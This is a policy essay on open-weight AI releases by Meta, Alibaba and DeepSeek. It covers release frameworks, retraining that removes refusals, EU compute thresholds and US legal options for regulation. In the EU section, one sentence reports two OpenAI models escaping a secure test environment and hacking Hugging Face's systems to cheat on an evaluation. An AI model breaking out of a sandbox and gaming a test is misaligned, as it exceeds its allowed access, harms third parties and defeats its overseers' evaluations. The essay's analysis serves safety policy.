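Meta mixed open and closed releases in the year before August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It then published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model, under a permissive licence and promised to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta also announced an independent board structure to govern model releases. Verdict reports that Meta assessed Glimmer specifically for open release, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates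 the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

The larger release came in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion per token. Meta released it under its own licence, which has commercial limits. The company gave the open version extra safety training and says the model met the thresholds its framework sets for release. It left the detailed results to a separate model card and a full evaluation report that it described as "available soon". The announcement does not mention a base version or any attempt by Meta to make the model more dangerous as a test.

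Meta had made such a commitment earlier, in the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It says that if it considers releasing a model's weights, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous fields to estimate the most the model could do. A trial run can only show a minimum, but the intention is right. It also says it will test its safeguards on the assumption that attackers can keep training the model. This is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a change from 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no mention of such an effort by any of the three companies.

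For hacking, Meta sets out the steps:

1. It gives the model simple challenges, ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and stops.
2. If the model does better, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not release it until it has run harder tests.
3. The rating stays high if, for example, the model completes an attack on a company-sized network without setting off an alarm, or writes a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.
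4. Meta then releases the model only if safeguards bring the risk back down to moderate.

The fourth step is nearly impossible to satisfy with open weights. Meta says safeguards must withstand the attacks that are realistic given how it releases the model, but no known safeguard reliably survives retraining. If Meta applied its own rule strictly, it would have to withhold the weights of any model it rated high-risk for hacking.

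This problem may already have arisen in biology. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the original closed model's chemical and biological risk was probably high before safeguards and acceptable with them. But a closed model's safeguards include filters that Meta runs on its own servers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, says extra safety training makes the open model more robust when it runs without such filters. But OpenAI's researchers trained away almost all of gpt-oss's refusals. To show that Muse Spark Open is safe to publish, Meta would need evidence either that the model is less capable in biology than the first assessment suggested, or that its safeguards survive retraining.

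The same PyTorch post offers software for fine-tuning and RL on the new model from the day of release, and expresses excitement about how far the community can take it. It also notes that the model shares its base with Muse Spark 1.3, a closed model Meta launched about six weeks earlier. Meta had therefore already seen what another round of its own post-training could get from that base, and could have used 1.3 as a first estimate of what outsiders might reach.

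The framework covers less of what happens after release. Meta presumes that minor changes to a model, including minor fine-tuning and new tools, leave its risk rating unchanged. That presumption is convenient for a company that updates its products every few weeks, but a small training run can add a lot of capability, as R1-Zero showed. Larger gains in dangerous fields require a new report when Meta itself releases the improved model. Meta also says it will promptly update a report if circumstances change its earlier assessment, and it could choose to apply this to a new RL recipe. By October Meta was citing a framework with a different name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and it can change any of these rules because they are its own.

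### What China's government has decided

The Chinese government has the most direct power over Alibaba and DeepSeek. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means, and that it evidently didn't regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, and some observers took this as a final endorsement. Webster points out that Xi turned next to security and control, and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese law on generative AI also pairs development with security. Webster thinks officials want both and have not settled how to balance them.

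They have good reasons to leave things as they are. Open models put Chinese technology into foreign products, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American models. Webster also says that publishing the weights is more attractive to Chinese start-ups because they have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model. If so, American limits on chip sales have given Chinese companies another reason to release models that nobody can withdraw.

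Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely, but a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. Reasoning RL could create such a threat, because hacking is the dangerous ability that outsiders can most easily train, and Chinese banks and power companies also run on flawed software. But if the government acted only after an attack, it could affect only later models. It might also prefer to stop companies from releasing weights at all instead of asking them for better tests.

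### What the European AI Office can ask for

On paper the EU treats the three companies alike, because the AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market. Whether a model is subject to the strict duties depends first on its training compute, which outsiders can estimate with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, near the published estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴. Turned round, it shows how much text each new model would have needed to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining alone:

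| Model | Weights used per token | Text needed to pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95 billion | 18 trillion tokens |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 8 to 16 billion | 104 to 208 trillion tokens |

DeepSeek says it trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used at least half as many, Qwen3.8 passed the threshold, and Alibaba must notify the Commission and run adversarial tests. Muse Spark Open would pass it too if Meta used as much text as DeepSeek did. By this method, pretraining V4.1-Flash took at most about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so DeepSeek would have had to use more compute for RL than for pretraining to reach the threshold. The model that scored highest on a hacking test in DeepSeek's own table therefore probably has the lightest duties of the three, unless the Commission designates it because of results like that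 one.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to a model. The documents matter most for an open model such as Qwen3.8, because anyone can already download the model itself. Only Alibaba can say how much text and compute it used, what its internal tests found and how the model responded to RL, and the AI Office could ask for this information.

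A rule that made Alibaba train a model to attack computers before release would also need to require strong isolation for the test. Stan reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment through an unknown flaw in other software and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation.

The evaluation unit's 36 staff can't question everyone, and voluntary help is limited. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August.

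The AI Office has more leverage over Meta and Alibaba than over DeepSeek. Meta earns a great deal in Europe, and Alibaba sells cloud services there, so a fine or a sales ban would hurt both. Either penalty would hurt DeepSeek less because it gives its weights away. If DeepSeek ignored an order, the Commission could press hosting companies to remove the model, but copies would remain.

### American proposals

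In the United States, the strongest current commitments are voluntary. Meta and five other companies joined the White House accord of September 2026, but Alibaba and DeepSeek are not parties to it. Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor with enough access could check whether Meta really trained Muse Spark Open in dangerous fields before publishing it.

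State laws may not fill the gap. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would need training on about 400 trillion tokens of text, or a very large amount of RL, to count as a frontier model under California law.

In their November 2026 report, the House committees that investigated Chinese open models recommended keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. This would protect some American users from hidden flaws and from dependence on a Chinese supplier, but it would do little to stop a criminal from downloading DeepSeek's weights and training them to hack a hospital. MacCarthy's proposal for a government review of every model, open or closed, would better address capabilities added after release, provided that the reviewers train the models before judging them.

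A licence to publish weights would face two legal obstacles. The first is that American export controls, the obvious tool for keeping a technology from foreigners, generally don't cover technology that its owner has already made public. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on the weights of the most powerful models left out open ones, and in May the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Congress could write a new rule for open weights, but export controls only restrict technology leaving the country, so they would bind Meta but wouldn't keep Alibaba's Qwen models out of the United States.

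The other obstacle is the First Amendment. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. A company could argue that requiring a licence to publish weights restricts its speech. The government would answer that people can't read weights, that weights work more like a machine part than an essay, and that it is regulating what they do. No court appears to have settled the matter. A duty to test a model would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing it, because the company could still publish. A duty to announce the results might also be challenged, since the Constitution limits when the government can force a company to speak.

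### If the rules bind only Meta

Suppose Congress required Meta to test for capabilities that RL could add and to withhold the weights after a bad result, while Chinese companies carried on as before. One view is that the risk would move to Chinese models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Anyone denied Muse Spark Open could start from one of those. Cursor, a well-funded American company, chose a Chinese base model although it could have used an American one.

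On this view, the rule might even make things worse. Meta gave its open model extra safety training, while Alibaba's page reports none for Qwen3.8. If honest developers switched from Meta's model to Alibaba's, more products would run on a model with unknown safeguards, and American regulators could question fewer of the companies that release open models.

The opposite view is that the rule would not drive Meta out of open models, because a serious attempt at the worst case in one field might cost about $1 million. Meta already promises much of the work in its own framework, and it waited about ten weeks between launching Muse Spark 1.2 and publishing the weights, which is long enough for a training run. A legal duty would mainly make Meta keep that promise and show the results. Other developers could then copy the tests, and a body like AISI could run them on Chinese models without asking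 permission.

Meta's model could also turn out to be more dangerous than the Chinese ones. Two models with the same published score can respond very differently to RL, so a model that trails today might lead in hacking after a month of training. Without testing, nobody will know until someone has done that training.

The two answers concern different duties. Requiring Meta to test its models would shift very little activity to China, because Meta would still publish most of them. Requiring it to withhold them would shift a lot if equally good Chinese weights were available, but almost nothing if Meta's model would be clearly more dangerous after the same training. A sensible rule would therefore make Meta test every model and withhold one only if, after training, it was much more dangerous than the best rival trained the same way. The steady rise in what all open models can do would continue,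 because Washington can't stop it by regulating Meta.

Congress could reduce the imbalance by tying the duty to a model's distribution instead of its developer's nationality. Meta lists Hugging Face, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several smaller hosting firms among the outlets for Muse Spark Open. If each of them could offer a large open model only after someone had tested it for capabilities that further training could add, Alibaba would have to supply those tests or lose its easiest route to American customers. Honest users would face some delay and have fewer models to choose from. A determined attacker would still get Qwen from Alibaba's own hub, ModelScope.
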